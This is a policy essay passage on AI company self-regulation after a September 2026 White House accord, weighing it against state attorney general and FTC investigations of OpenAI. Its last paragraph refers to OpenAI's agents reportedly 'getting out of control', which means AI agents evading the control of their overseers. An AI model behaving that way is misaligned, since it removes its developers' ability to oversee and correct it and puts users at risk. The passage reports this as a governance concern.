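On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police".

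Voluntary rules can still help, as the Cadbury Report seems to have done in Britain. But British companies that chose not to follow the report had to explain why, and American companies that ignored the rules of 2002–2003 could be delisted from the stock exchange. An accord without either kind of pressure is most likely to change companies that were going to act anyway. OpenAI already counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee. A new committee at Meta would still answer to a board that Mark Zuckerberg controls.

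State attorneys general have more power, though they have mostly used it after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's Rob Bonta said the concessions he had won would ensure that the company prioritised safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). *OpenAI Report Card* notes that his office is now investigating the Hugging Face attack. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general are separately looking into how OpenAI protects users, children and personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded safety documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

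These officials are the closest equivalent AI developers have to the regulator that closed Peach Bottom, although none of them can shut down a training run with a single order. Their more immediate advantage is access to information. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the California and Delaware offices, and an investigator can demand emails and minutes that critics will never see. California's inquiry could therefore establish when the SSC first heard that OpenAI's agents were getting out of control and what its members did next.
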